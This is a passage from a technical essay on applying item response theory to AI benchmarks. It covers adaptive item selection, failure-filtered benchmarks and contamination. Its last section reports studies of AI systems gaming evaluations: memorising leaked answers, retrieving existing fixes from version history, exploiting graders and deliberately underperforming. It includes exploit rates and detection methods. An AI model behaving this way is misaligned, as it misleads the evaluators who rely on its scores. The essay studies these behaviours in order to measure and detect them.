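| Random items, ability | 14.1 | 8.4 | 18.2 | 10.9 |
| Fluid Benchmarking | 10.1 | 8.3 | 10.7 | 4.9 |

With 500 items, adaptive selection barely improved the rank distance over random selection with the same model, but it cut the variation by more than half. With 10 items, it improved both. Adaptive selection is therefore more useful for checking whether a training run is progressing than for producing a one-off ranking from a long test.

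The preference for high discrimination also kept out faulty questions. Tests of 100 MMLU items contained an average of 0.75 mislabelled items with random selection and 0.01 with Fluid Benchmarking. The number of items needed for a given precision varied during training. In one example, Hofmann and colleagues stopped the test once the standard error was smaller than the average gap between neighbouring models on a leaderboard. This took about 20 items early in training and more than 80 midway through.

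Li and colleagues built a similar system, ATLAS, for finished models. They calibrated a three-parameter item response model on 90% of a set of more than 3,000 language models and tested it on the rest. For each held-out model, they compared the ability estimate from the short test with the estimate from all the items. The table gives the average absolute difference between the two estimates when ATLAS stopped at a standard error of 0.1.

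| Benchmark | ATLAS | Items used | 100 random items |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 0.157 | 41 | 0.240 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.064 | 48 | 0.103 |
| WinoGrande | 0.155 | 70 | 0.167 |

HellaSwag has 5,600 items in their data, so the saving is large. But the error is too large for the reported precision. If the standard error really were 0.1, the average absolute difference from the true ability would be about 0.08. The actual difference is close to that on TruthfulQA, but about twice as high on HellaSwag and WinoGrande. Raising the standard error limit on HellaSwag from 0.1 to 0.3 increased the difference only to 0.165.

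Overestimated discriminations are one possible explanation. To reach a standard error of 0.1 with 41 items, each item must contribute information of about 2.4, which requires an estimated discrimination of at least 3.1. Many of the items with estimates this high were probably overestimated by chance. Dependence between similar items could also make the standard errors too small, and the results don't show how much each cause contributes. The full-length and short estimates use the same item parameters, so comparing them can't reveal an error that affects both.

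The item parameters transferred fairly well to models outside the calibration set. Li and colleagues calibrated ARC, a set of science questions, without any of the 321 models in the Mixtral family, and tested those models. The average error in ability was 0.091, compared with 0.084 for a random split. When they calibrated only on models released before May 2024 and tested 322 later ones, the error rose to 0.126. The loss of accuracy is modest, but all the models come from one public leaderboard, and the later ones are still much weaker than current frontier systems.

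### Continuous items leave little to adapt

Adaptive tests work because an item is informative for some respondents and nearly useless for others. In the thresholds model, a purely continuous item has no such preference. Its information is α² with normal F and α²/3 with logistic F, whatever the respondent's ability, and a similar result holds for any smooth F. If x stands for α(θ − δ(Y)), the slope of the log-likelihood is α · f′(x)/f(x), and x has density f for every respondent and every item. Averaging the squared slope gives

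I = α² ∫ f′(x)² / f(x) dx.

Neither θ nor the difficulty function appears in it.

If all the items are continuous, a program that selects by information therefore gives every respondent the items in the same order, from highest discrimination to lowest, regardless of difficulty. A fixed test of the most discriminating items would be identical. A stopping rule based on the standard error doesn't make the test adaptive either, because every respondent reaches the limit after the same number of items. With normal F and α = 2 for every item, for instance, both weak and strong systems need 25 items to reach a standard error of 0.1.

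This increases the effect of chance errors in the discriminations. In a pass/fail test, respondents of different ability get different items, so an overestimated discrimination affects only some of them. With continuous items, every respondent gets the same 20 or 30 items with the most inflated estimates.

Graded items behave more like pass/fail items. The table compares three items with logistic F and α = 1. The pass/fail item has difficulty 0.5, and the graded item has difficulties −1, 0, 1 and 2, as in earlier examples.

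| Ability | Pass or fail | Five grades | Continuous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.250 | 0.319 | 0.333 |
| 2.5 | 0.105 | 0.250 | 0.333 |
| 4.5 | 0.018 | 0.070 | 0.333 |
| 6.5 | 0.002 | 0.011 | 0.333 |

The five grades keep the item useful over a wider range of ability than the pass/fail item, but its information falls in much the same way once nearly every answer gets the top grade. Tutz plotted the information of three items with ten grades each. Each curve had a peak, and the hardest item's peak was at the highest ability. Matching graded items to respondents is therefore worthwhile, but less so when the thresholds are further apart.

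Real percentage scores often behave partly like graded scores and partly like continuous ones, because answers pile up at 0% and 100%. In the earlier example with δ(y) = 2y − 1, if scores beyond the ends count as 0% or 100%, the information is 0.32 at ability 0 but only 0.11 at ability 3, where 88% of scores are perfect, and 0.02 at ability 5. Before building an adaptive test for a rubric, an evaluator should check how often strong systems get full marks. If they rarely do, a short fixed test of discriminating items will work as well as an adaptive one under this model, but if they often do, adaptive selection can avoid giving them items that are too easy to measure them well.

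In a bank that mixes formats, the same rule would use up the continuous items first. With equal discriminations, a continuous item provides information of 0.333, more than the maximum for any pass/fail or graded item in the table. A respondent might then finish the test without attempting any hacking tasks, because the items scored as rubric percentages were expected to provide more information. Li and colleagues warn that shortened benchmarks can overemphasise narrow skills unless the selection balances their content. A quota for each format would prevent this and would also limit the influence of any single AI judge.

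### A model in which middling scores are the most informative

Researchers have nevertheless built adaptive tests for continuous scores, using a different response model. Balkır, Pernthaller and colleagues (2026), in *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items*, assume that a score between 0 and 1 follows a normal distribution with mean and variance

μ = F(θ − δ), with logistic F, and σ² = k · μ(1 − μ).

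The variance is k times that of a pass/fail score with the same mean, so it is largest at μ = 0.5 and shrinks as μ approaches 0 or 1. The model is therefore heteroskedastic, meaning that its variance is not constant. All items of a benchmark share one k, and 1/√k acts as a common discrimination α.

Balkır and colleagues select items using the information α²μ(1 − μ), the same formula as for a pass/fail item. It peaks where the expected score is one half, so strong models get hard items and weak models get easy ones. The thresholds model gives a different result because its variance changes differently with the expected score. Information is roughly the squared slope of the expected score divided by the score's variance. As the expected score rises from 50% to 95%, the slope becomes 5.3 times smaller. In the thresholds model with a log-odds difficulty function, the standard deviation also becomes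 about 5.3 times smaller when the noise is small, so the information stays about the same. In the heteroskedastic model, the standard deviation becomes only 2.3 times smaller, so the noise near the ends is large compared with the effect of ability.

Balkır and colleagues checked their formula for how fast the noise shrinks by grouping items by expected score and comparing the observed variance in each group with the formula's prediction. The formula fit better than a constant variance in only three of nine cases, with a best R² of 0.36. In some cases it fit far worse, with an R² as low as −1,524. Their peak at middling scores therefore comes from an assumption that most of their data contradict. This doesn't establish the thresholds model's version, which they didn't test.

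Their information formula also leaves out a term. Because the variance depends on ability, the spread of the scores is itself a clue to ability, and the full information is

α²μ(1 − μ) + (1 − 2μ)²/2.

The extra term is zero in the middle of the range of expected scores and rises to one half at the ends. It doesn't change the order of the items as long as α is above √2, which held in eight of the nine cases. In the ninth, α was about 1.39, and the full formula ranked items highest when their expected score was close to 0 or 1. The quality of the ranking fell from 0.673 to 0.377 on the scale explained below. Leaving the term out was sensible, since it is useful only if the variance formula is right.

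### Ranking models with 2% of the items

Balkır and colleagues wanted to rank models rather than measure each one to a fixed precision. Their program gives every model at least ten items, ranks the models, and calculates a confidence level for the order of each neighbouring pair. It then tests only models in pairs whose order is still uncertain, favouring models that are imprecisely measured or cheap to run. It stops when every neighbouring pair reaches 95% confidence or the budget runs out, and reports any unresolved pairs as ties. This kind of stopping rule saves items even if all items are equally informative for every model, because two models far apart in ability need fewer items to rank than two close ones.

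They tested 21 models from six families on five tasks: two kinds of summary, translation from Turkish, open-ended questions, and finding personal data in documents. Some tasks had more than one metric, such as word overlap with a reference answer or an AI judge's rating, for nine dataset-metric pairs in total. In each of five rounds, they calibrated the items on 17 models and ranked the other four. They estimated each item's difficulty from its average score and dropped items on which weaker models did better than stronger ones.

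They compared the program with two alternatives of the same cost. One gave random items to random models, and the other gave every model the same subset of items, chosen for their correlation with the total score. They measured success by Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs ranked in the same order as in the full evaluation minus the share ranked in the opposite order.

| Method | Mean τ, random held-out models | Mean τ, unseen families |
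|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| Fixed subset | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Random items | 0.62 | 0.58 |

The adaptive program used 87 items in total for four models, about 2% of the full evaluation. If there are no exact ties, a τ of 0.75 means about 87% of pairs were in the right order, compared with 81% for random items.

The advantage over the fixed subset is small. The two methods were each best on four of the nine pairs of dataset and metric, and random items were best on the ninth. The fixed subset is close to what the thresholds model would select for continuous scores, because its items were chosen for how well they separate strong models from weak ones, regardless of difficulty. So the experiment gives little reason to choose items by matching their difficulty to a model's ability rather than by how well they discriminate. But the methods also differed in how they scored the models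 and spread the budget, so the experiment isn't a clean test of the two ideas.

When the program gave a confident order for two models, it was right 99% of the time. But it reported 51% of pairs as ties, about twice the 26% that the full evaluation could not separate. On the personal-data task, it reported 61% as ties when only 7% were. Its confidence applies to each pair separately, and Balkır and colleagues calculate that with five models, the chance of at least one wrong order could reach 18%.

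Early stopping lowered τ only slightly, from 0.78 to 0.75, compared with a test that gave every model as many items as the most-tested model had received. It used 32% fewer items and cost 39% less.

The 2% figure leaves out calibration, for which Balkır and colleagues ran 17 models on every item at four settings of temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are. This took as much work as 68 full evaluations, so the method saves money only after about 70 further evaluations. A model's answers at different temperatures are also closely related, and the setting had no effect on some models, so the difficulties are based on at most 17 independent respondents.

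For the last column of the table, they calibrated the items on 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Meta and ranked three from other families: Mixtral, Qwen3-32b and Amazon's Nova Pro. They conclude that item difficulties transfer across families, but the average combines opposite results. On TruthfulQA, the dataset of open-ended questions, the fixed subset tended to reverse the order of the three models, with τ of −0.33 and −0.27 on the two metrics, while the adaptive program scored 0.87 and 0.57. On the other seven pairs of dataset and metric, the fixed subset averaged 0.90 and the adaptive program 0.78.

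The overall advantage of the adaptive program thus comes from one set of questions. On one of that set's two metrics, all 21 models scored within 0.7 percentage points of each other. On the other, the judge was an OpenAI model, from one of the families used for calibration. Three models also give only three pairs to rank. The result is a warning that a fixed subset can fail on new families without any visible sign, but three models are too few to show that adaptive selection avoids the same failure.

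## Items kept because models failed them

Many benchmark builders run some AI models on a pool of candidate items and publish only the items those models failed. They discard the scores they used to select the items, whereas an adaptive test keeps the scores that decided which items a respondent saw.

For *Humanity's Last Exam*, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) tested expert-written questions on several frontier models and rejected those the models could answer. More than 70,000 attempts left about 13,000 questions for human review, and the published set has 2,500. The argument for ignoring adaptive selection doesn't apply here, because it requires a record of every score that influenced which questions were kept.

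### Chance failures and stable failures

Suppose a reference model passes each of 1,000 items with probability 0.6, and the builder keeps the roughly 400 it fails. The model's recorded score on those items is 0, but it would score about 60% on a fresh run because the failures were due to chance. If the model instead always passes 600 of the items and always fails the other 400, its recorded score on the kept items is also 0, and it would score 0 again on a fresh run. The first run alone is not enough to tell the two cases apart.

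If the pass probabilities of the candidates have mean m and variance v, the expected fresh score on the failed items is

m − v / (1 − m).

For example, if half the items have a pass probability of 0.9 and the other half have 0.3, the mean m is 0.6 and the variance v is 0.09, so a fresh run on the kept items scores 37.5%.

Fitting an item response model to the recorded scores doesn't correct for this selection. The reference model failed every item that was kept, so its best-fitting ability is minus infinity. With a panel of models the error is finite but still large. Suppose eight equally able models each pass every item with probability 0.6, and the benchmark builder keeps the items that fewer than half of them pass. About 17% of the items are kept, with a recorded pass rate of 33%. A Rasch model fitted to those scores overestimates the items' difficulty by 1.1 logits.

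The failures in *Humanity's Last Exam* seem to have been mostly stable. Models that predate its January 2025 release scored between 2.7% and 13.4% on the final questions. Phan and colleagues attribute the nonzero scores to noise in the models' answers.

### Humanity's First Exam

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a more recent benchmark, applies a much weaker filter to much easier questions. It tests how reliably models do simple tasks, such as counting the mugs in a picture. Kelly and colleagues ran each candidate question four times on each of five models and kept it if at least one of the 20 runs failed. They then wrote variants of each question, which had to cause at least one failure in 28 runs on seven models. After human checks, 544 prompts remained, in 136 families of four.

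One failure in 20 runs is weak evidence that a question is difficult. A question that every model passes 95% of the time has a 64% chance of being kept by the filter, and at a 99% pass rate the chance is still 18%.

Kelly and colleagues later ran the final prompts six times on many models, including four of the original five. These aren't retests of each model's own failures, because one model's error was enough to keep a prompt for all of them. But the results do show how often failures repeat. Let q₁ be the chance that one run fails, q₂ the chance that two runs of the same prompt both fail, and so on. Then

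P(four passes) = 1 − 4q₁ + 6q₂ − 4q₃ + q₄.

Kelly and colleagues report P(four passes), q₁ and q₄ (as pass rates). The unknown q₃ can't be smaller than q₄, and three failures followed by a pass can't be more common than two failures followed by a pass. These limits give a narrow range for q₂, and therefore for the chance that a model passes a prompt it has just failed.

| Model used in the filter | Score on the final prompts | Chance of passing after one failed run |
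|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 84.5% | 16–22% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.6% | 29–37% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 64.7% | 21–28% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60.0% | 11–15% |

So most failures on the final prompts are stable, though a substantial minority are due to chance. If a model were run again on the prompts it failed, it would score above 0 but far below its score on the whole benchmark.

Sixteen of the 18 models in the main comparison were released after Kelly and colleagues had collected the prompts, so these models' errors did not count towards the failures required to keep a prompt. But Kelly and colleagues used answers from some of the evaluated models in later quality checks and in choosing which variant of each question to drop. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, passed 97.8% of runs. As the researchers acknowledge, they chose the prompts to expose blind spots, so this pass rate is not an estimate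 of how often the model gets everyday questions right.

They also fitted a two-parameter logistic model to 84,864 scores from 26 combinations of model and reasoning effort, and used it to choose which fifth of the prompts to publish. Those scores came from six new runs per prompt, so chance failures during filtering did not inflate the difficulties. But they chose the most discriminating prompts within each difficulty group, which favours prompts whose discrimination was overestimated by chance.

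### Difficulty that is specific to the filter models

A filter can also make a benchmark harder for the models used in the filtering than for others of equal ability. Li (2026), in *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, proves that a model's own vote can never raise its score on the kept items if the builder scores the same answers used for the vote. The vote changes the outcome only when the other models' votes leave an item exactly at the threshold, and the item is then kept only if the model fails it.

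Li measured the size of this penalty by drawing random panels from archived results. On the coding benchmark BigCodeBench, voting lowered a model's score by 4.07 percentage points with a panel of eight and by 0.39 with a panel of 96. The penalty was only about a third as large when Li scored the models' answers to a reworded version of the same tasks, which had not been used in the vote. This suggests that most of the penalty came from the particular answers used in the vote, and the rest from weaknesses that persist across prompts.

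Models related to those on the panel are affected too. When half of an eight-model panel came from one line of models, other models from that line, which had not voted, scored 0.66 points lower relative to similar models from other lines than they did with a more varied panel.

How much this selection changes rankings depends on how hard the kept items are. MMLU-Pro used eight models as a filter, removing MMLU questions that more than half of them answered correctly, and the remaining questions were then reviewed. Li compared 75 models on all the MMLU questions and on those that survived, and 261 of 2,775 pairs changed order, against 16 to 39 for random subsets of the same size. Most of these changes involved models that were close to guessing on the surviving questions. Among models that scored at least 30% on them, 7 of 595 pairs changed order, which is within the range for random subsets.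 When Li added models derived from the filter models, 36 reversals were statistically clear, and in all of them the model that fell behind was derived from Llama 2. Four of the eight filter models were Llama 2 models.

Ovcharov (2026) gives a more extreme example in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*. Ovcharov showed Claude Haiku 4.5 only the answer options for 11,990 multiple-choice questions from an exam for Ukrainian judges, in eight shuffled orders, and removed the items that Haiku got right in at least five of them. With the question still hidden, Haiku scored 20.4% on the remaining 8,128 items, below the 25% expected from guessing, while GPT-5.6, which had no part in the filtering, scored 51.5%. The filter created differential item functioning because it removed items that Haiku could guess but left many that a stronger model could guess.

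Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) had already found the same pattern in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, where they filtered four datasets with 18 models. The ranking of the evaluated models depended on which model did the filtering, and models built on the same base as the filter model did especially badly. The filters also kept a disproportionate number of examples on which human annotators disagreed.

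Items with wrong answer keys easily survive a filter that keeps only the items a model fails, because a model that gives the right answer is marked wrong. Suppose 50 of 1,000 candidate items have a wrong key, and the filter model is marked correct on 90% of the sound items and none of the faulty ones. The builder keeps 95 sound items and all 50 faulty ones, so the share of faulty items rises from 5% to 34%. *HLE-Verified* (2026) checked and revised the questions in *Humanity's Last Exam*, and the average accuracy of eight models rose by 7 to 10 percentage points. On questions where the original wording or answer was wrong, it rose by 30 to 40 points.

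### Graded scores lose their upper thresholds

With graded items, a filter can remove all the evidence about the higher grades. Suppose a builder keeps only items on which a reference model scored 2 or lower out of 4. Because none of that model's scores on the kept items is above 2, fitting to them gives infinite estimates for δ(2) and δ(3), the difficulties of scoring above 2 and above 3. The estimates of the lower difficulties are also too high.

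For example, suppose many items have the same difficulties, −1, 0, 1 and 2, with logistic F and α = 1, and the reference model has a known ability of 0.5. The model scores 2 or lower on 62% of the items. Among those items, 29% of the scores are 0, 31% are 1 and 39% are 2. The table shows the difficulties that best fit these proportions if the analyst ignores the filter.

| | δ(0) | δ(1) | δ(2) | δ(3) |
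|---|---|---|---|---|
| True difficulties | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Separate difficulty for each threshold | −0.4 | 0.9 | infinite | infinite |
| Straight-line difficulty function | −0.6 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 5.1 |

The model with separate difficulties reproduces the filtered proportions exactly, so a good fit doesn't show that the estimates are right. A flexible difficulty function such as a spline has the same problem, because it can also match the cut-off. The straight line can't produce a sudden cut-off, so its estimates stay finite, but they are still badly wrong. Its poor fit does give some warning, because it predicts that about 6% of scores will be above 2 when there are none.

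Filtering on a rubric percentage has the same effect on a continuous score. If the builder keeps only answers that score below 70%, the scores used for filtering can't show how hard it is to exceed 70%.

### Retiring items that everyone passes

Benchmark maintainers often do something similar after publication by dropping items that no longer separate the models. In *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*, Wang, Yu and Zhang (2026) ran each candidate item 40 times on nine models and kept it only if at least one model passed between 20% and 80% of the time. Land and Bikel dropped items on which all their models responded identically, not counting the models trained to score answers.

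Maintainers have a good reason to retire an item that every model passes, because its best-fitting difficulty is minus infinity and it provides no evidence about which model is better. But chance also affects which items are retired. Suppose ten models each pass every item 90% of the time, and the maintainer drops the items that all ten passed in a single run. About 35% of the items are dropped, and the recorded pass rate on the rest is 85%. In the next run it returns to 90%, which looks like progress although no model has changed. A Rasch model fitted to the old scores would overestimate the difficulty of the remaining items by about 0.5 logits.

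Running each item many times greatly reduces this problem. Under Wang and colleagues' rule, an item that all nine models pass 95% of the time has less than a 1% chance of being kept by luck, compared with 64% for a first-stage question in *Humanity's First Exam*.

Retiring easy items also makes a benchmark worse at measuring weak systems and at detecting when a new version starts failing easy tasks. A maintainer can avoid this by keeping the retired items in the bank, along with their difficulties, and giving those items only to systems for which they are informative.

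### Missing scores that a model can repair

Item response models handle some kinds of biased selection well. Kang extended the simulations of missing scores to 150 conditions, each with ten respondents and ten items. The share of missing scores ranged from 0 to 70%, and the difficulty gap between the easiest and hardest items ranged from 0.5 to 5. Which scores were missing depended on the items' difficulty. In the most extreme condition, the correlation between the ranking by average score and the true ranking fell to 0.24. When scores were instead missing at random, that correlation never fell below 0.77. The ranking from a two-parameter logistic model had a correlation of 0.993 or higher with the true ranking in every condition.

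As in the earlier scenarios, Kang generated the scores from that same model, so this is a best case for it.

The result also doesn't extend to items kept because models failed them. In Kang's simulation, whether a score was missing depended on the item's difficulty, which the item response model could estimate from the other respondents' scores, but with a failure filter it depends on the score itself. If the reference model in the earlier example failed 400 items by chance, accurate difficulty estimates from other respondents would only make its recorded score of 0 more surprising.

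### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is to discard the filter scores and run the filter models again on the kept items. This requires another evaluation, and it removes the effect of chance only if the new run can give different answers. Ovcharov notes that a model at temperature 0, a setting that removes most randomness, repeats its answer when the options are in the same order. In that case, the evaluator has to change the order or the wording. Even then, the kept items may remain unfairly hard for the filter models, because a new run does not remove the models' stable weaknesses.

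Leaving those models out of the comparison avoids that unfairness, but it may remove the strongest available systems, and it makes calibration less precise. Dropping five of 24 respondents raises the standard errors of the difficulties by about 12%, if the respondents are independent and equally informative. Relatives of the filter models can also still be penalized, so Li recommends reporting their results separately. In Li's experiments, larger panels reduced the penalty from a model's own vote, but not the extra penalty from related models on the panel.

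A builder can also set aside a random sample of the candidates before filtering and keep them all, whatever the scores. These unfiltered anchor items put the filter models and later models on a common scale, and make it possible to check whether the filtered items are harder for the filter models than their ability predicts. Many anchors will be too easy, though, and a Rasch item that a system passes 95% of the time gives about a fifth as much information as one it passes half the time. Detecting small effects also requires many anchors. With 100 anchors and a pass rate of 60%, the standard error is about 5 percentage points, which is more than the 4-point penalty Li found for a panel of eight.

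Finally, an analyst can model the filter by dividing the probability of the recorded scores by the probability that the item survived:

P(scores | kept) = P(scores) / P(kept).

With this correction, the analyst in the example with eight models would expect a recorded pass rate of 33% on items with a true pass rate of 60%, and could recover the right difficulty from enough items. But if the filter is a single pass/fail run of one model, both probabilities are the chance of a fail, so the ratio is always 1 and the scores contain no information about difficulty. In the graded example, the three remaining grades give only two independent proportions, too few to determine δ(0), δ(1) and δ(2), and they contain no information about δ(3).

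The correction also requires the exact rule and each filter model's scores, which benchmark builders rarely publish. Li recommends that they name the filter models, state how the rule treats ties and keep the scores for every item. Even then, a later human review may remove items for reasons that no formula describes. For MMLU-Pro, Li could not separate the effect of the eight filter models from the effect of the later review.

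## Memorised answers, exploited graders and deliberate underperformance

Keeping only failed items in a benchmark distorts the difficulties even if every score reflects honest work. An AI system may also have seen the answers in training, found a way to make the grader award full marks, or deliberately underperformed. Each of these changes the chance of scoring above y differently.

| Behaviour | Chance of scoring above y |
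|---|---|
| Honest work | F(α(θ − δ(y))) |
| Memorised item | F(α(θ − δ(y) + m)) |
| Exploit in a share π of runs | π + (1 − π) · F(α(θ − δ(y))) |
| Holding back evenly | F(α(θ − s − δ(y))) |
| Scoring zero on purpose in a share π of runs | (1 − π) · F(α(θ − δ(y))) |

Here m is how much easier memorisation makes the item, and s is how much ability the system hides. The exploit formula assumes that an exploit always earns the top score. A system that remembers a complete solution will also earn the top score, so the formula with m is better suited to partial memories.

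### When items leak

Memorisation is a form of differential item functioning in which the groups are systems that have seen the items and systems that haven't. If only a few items have leaked, those items look unusually easy for the exposed systems. If all items have leaked and the memorisation effect m is the same for each, m is added to ability θ on every item, and the exposed systems just look more able.

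As with model families, telling leaks from ability requires an assumption about the items. *Differential Item Functioning* (Wallin and Huang, 2026), a review of detection methods, discusses the assumption that the true ability gap is the one that minimises the total size of the item differences. For Rasch items, that gap is the median difference. Suppose an exposed system has the same true ability as the systems it is compared with, but each leaked item is 2 units easier for it. If 4 of 10 items have leaked, the median difference is 0, and the method correctly identifies the leaked items. If 6 have leaked, the median is 2, so the system looks 2 units more able and the 4 clean items look unfairly hard for it.

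Benchmark material does leak into training data. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examines a benchmark of 500 bugs from public Python projects. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a parameter missing from the task description, and the model's reasoning showed that it had memorised the parameter from a later release of the software. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about the tasks. Each model reproduced the original fix or exact details of the task description for some tasks.

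Evaluators usually drop almost impossible items because nearly all honest systems fail them, so the items can't separate those systems. The same pattern makes these items good at detecting leaked answers. If an honest system passes such an item 1% of the time and a system that remembers the answer passes 90% of the time, a single pass multiplies the odds that the system remembers the answer by 90.

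Most audits have weaker evidence and need many items. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, treat a partly leaked benchmark as a mixture of seen and clean items. An auditor measures something on each item, such as how predictable the model finds the text, and compares the average with that of known clean items. Let e be the difference between the averages for seen and clean items, divided by the standard deviation among clean items. For an 80% chance of detecting a leak at a false-positive rate of 5%, the audit needs roughly

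(2.49 / (share leaked × e))² items.

With e = 0.5, the formula gives about 100 items if half the benchmark has leaked and about 2,500 if a tenth has. The formula was unreliable at small sample sizes, failing in all nine experiments that tested it directly. Simulating the planned test gave safer numbers. Several answers to the same item count as one observation. An audit that finds no leakage is therefore weak evidence of a clean benchmark unless it had enough items.

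A clear anomaly may not reveal its cause. Skywork-Reward V2 matched many wrong answer keys, but Land and Bikel say the responses alone can't show whether the model had trained on the benchmark's labels or its developers had tuned it too closely to the benchmark in other ways.

### When runs jump to the top score

If a respondent with ability 0.5 gets the top grade on the earlier item (difficulties −1, 0, 1 and 2) by exploiting the grader in 20% of its runs, its chances of scoring above 0, 1, 2 and 3 rise from 0.818, 0.622, 0.378 and 0.182 to 0.854, 0.698, 0.502 and 0.346. The log-odds rise by 0.27, 0.34, 0.51 and 0.86. A change in ability or in the item's location cannot produce this pattern, because it would shift all four log-odds by the same amount.

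If P is the honest chance of passing a threshold, the exploit raises the log-odds by

log(1 + π / ((1 − π) · P)),

so the rise is largest where an honest pass is rare. The table shows the rises for three respondents that all exploit the grader in 20% of runs.

| Ability | Above 0 | Above 1 | Above 2 | Above 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1.5 | 0.51 | 0.86 | 1.46 | 2.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.51 | 0.86 |
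| 2.5 | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.34 |

Given many such items, an analyst who doesn't know about the exploit would estimate the middle respondent's ability at 1.07 instead of 0.5. At that ability, the model predicts 28% top grades and 11% zeros, but the respondent gets 35% and 15%. If the difficulties were estimated from honest respondents' scores, a chi-squared test at the 5% level has an 80% chance of detecting this mismatch with about 200 graded scores.

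If the evaluator records only whether each score is above 2, the mismatch disappears. The pass rate rises from 38% to 50%, exactly as it would for an honest respondent whose ability was 0.51 higher. Pass/fail items can still reveal the exploit if their difficulties vary, because the respondent will pass at least 20% of even the hardest ones. This 20% floor resembles the guessing parameter in the three-parameter model, but it belongs to the respondent instead of the item.

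Detection is easier if the evaluator also knows the system's honest grades, for instance from a version of the test with the exploit closed. The formula of Shihab and colleagues then gives about 35 runs to find the exploit by counting top grades, 70 by averaging all grades and 95 by using a pass mark of "above 2". The formula is unreliable for numbers this small, but their order is plausible because the exploit adds only top grades.

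This assumes that few of the calibration models used the exploit. Suppose instead that they all have abilities near 0.5 and exploit the item in 20% of runs. The fitted difficulties become −1.27, −0.34, 0.49 and 1.14. They increase from grade to grade, as difficulties must, and reproduce the observed grades exactly, so the fit looks perfect. But a new model with ability 0.5 that doesn't use the exploit would get an ability estimate of about 0.02 from such items. For counts or rubric percentages, a spline could fit the exploited scores in the same way, by flattening the difficulty function near the top.

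The exploit is easier to detect when the calibration models vary widely in ability, because one difficulty function can match the distorted grades at only one ability. A respondent with ability −1.5 would get the top grade 3% of the time without the exploit, but gets it 22% of the time with it. The fitted model partly fits this pattern by lowering the item's discrimination, so evaluators should look for top grades among their weakest models.

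If stronger models exploit more often, the discrimination may instead be overestimated. Suppose a model with ability 0 is honest, a model with ability 1 exploits in 20% of runs, and both take a Rasch item of difficulty 0. The gap in their log-odds is 1.29 instead of 1, so the item appears to provide 67% more information than it does. An adaptive test would then favour the items that models can exploit, and if its selection is predictable, developers also know which items are worth memorising.

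### How often systems exploit graders

In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, a study from the coding company Cursor, Jain used an AI auditor to read 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8, at its maximum effort setting, on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Pro. In 63% of its successful attempts, the model had found the existing fix, mostly on the public web or in the project's version history, instead of working one out. To measure how much these exploits raised the score, Jain removed the version history, blocked most internet access and reran the test. The score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%.

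By these numbers, about 55% of all attempts passed with a retrieved fix, yet sealing the environment lowered the score by only 14 points. If sealing had no other effect, the model could have solved roughly three quarters of those tasks without retrieving a fix. The share of successes that involve an exploit can therefore greatly overstate how much the exploit inflates the score.

Sealing also changed the order of the models on a related benchmark, SWE-bench Multilingual.

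| Model (effort) | Standard | Sealed |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 (max) | 91.2% | 82.0% |
| Composer 2.5 | 79.2% | 71.6% |
| GPT-5.4 (xhigh) | 79.0% | 75.2% |
| Opus 4.6 (max) | 76.3% | 76.1% |

Opus 4.6 moved from last to second. No single adjustment to the item difficulties could correct the standard scores, because the open environment barely helped Opus 4.6 and helped the other three by different amounts. Jain reports that Composer 2.5, Cursor's own model, had the largest gap on SWE-bench Pro, at 20.7 points. *SWE-Bench Pro Verified* (2026), an article about an academic study of the same benchmark, reports that one highly ranked model's score fell 21.48 points after the researchers closed the leaks.

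Other benchmarks can serve as anchors. In *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, Adams, Patankar and Martin describe how, at the AI company Poolside, a training run's score on SWE-bench Pro jumped by 20% over a weekend to about 64%. They suspected an exploit because no other benchmark showed the jump, and found that the model was reading the solutions in the version history.

A system can pass a task it hasn't solved without exploiting the grader. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro tasks are broken, and human reviewers judged 9.4% to have tests weak enough to pass an incomplete fix. A weak test makes the item easier for every system that writes such a fix. The item may then have the same difficulty for all systems, but it no longer measures whether the bug is fixed.

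Exploit rates vary widely between evaluations. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave 13 models office-style computing tasks with shortcuts available, such as a file that contains the answers. Exploit rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Each model had only 75 runs, counting a chain of tasks as one run, so a rate of 0% is compatible with a true rate of about 4%. Closing the shortcuts removed 87.7% of exploits without reducing success on the tasks. Thaman scored correctness and exploitation separately, so an analyst can decide later how to treat exploited runs.

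In *OWE-Bench* (2026), which tests long engineering tasks, 38 of 2,912 trials (1.3%) contained an attempted exploit, and setting the affected scores to zero changed no model's mean by more than 0.13 points. Its grader uses a clean copy of the code that the models can't alter. *SpecBench* (2026) reports much higher exploit rates of 78.5% and 44.1% on two sets of coding tasks. In the first set, GPT-5.1-Codex exploited the tests least often but gained the most when it did, so its scores can't be corrected using the exploit rate alone.

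*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a survey from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, cites studies that disagree on whether stronger models exploit graders more. Task difficulty seems to affect how often models cheat. The evaluation organisation METR (2026) found cheating in at least 16% of apparently successful runs on tasks that take people more than 8 hours. If cheating is concentrated on long tasks, it most distorts the hardest items, which separate the strongest systems.

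Results can depend heavily on how such runs are treated. METR (2026) estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, the task length in human working time at which the model succeeds half the time. The estimate was 11.3 hours with exploits counted as failures, 71 hours with those runs discarded and over 270 hours with exploits counted as successes. METR considered none of these numbers robust.

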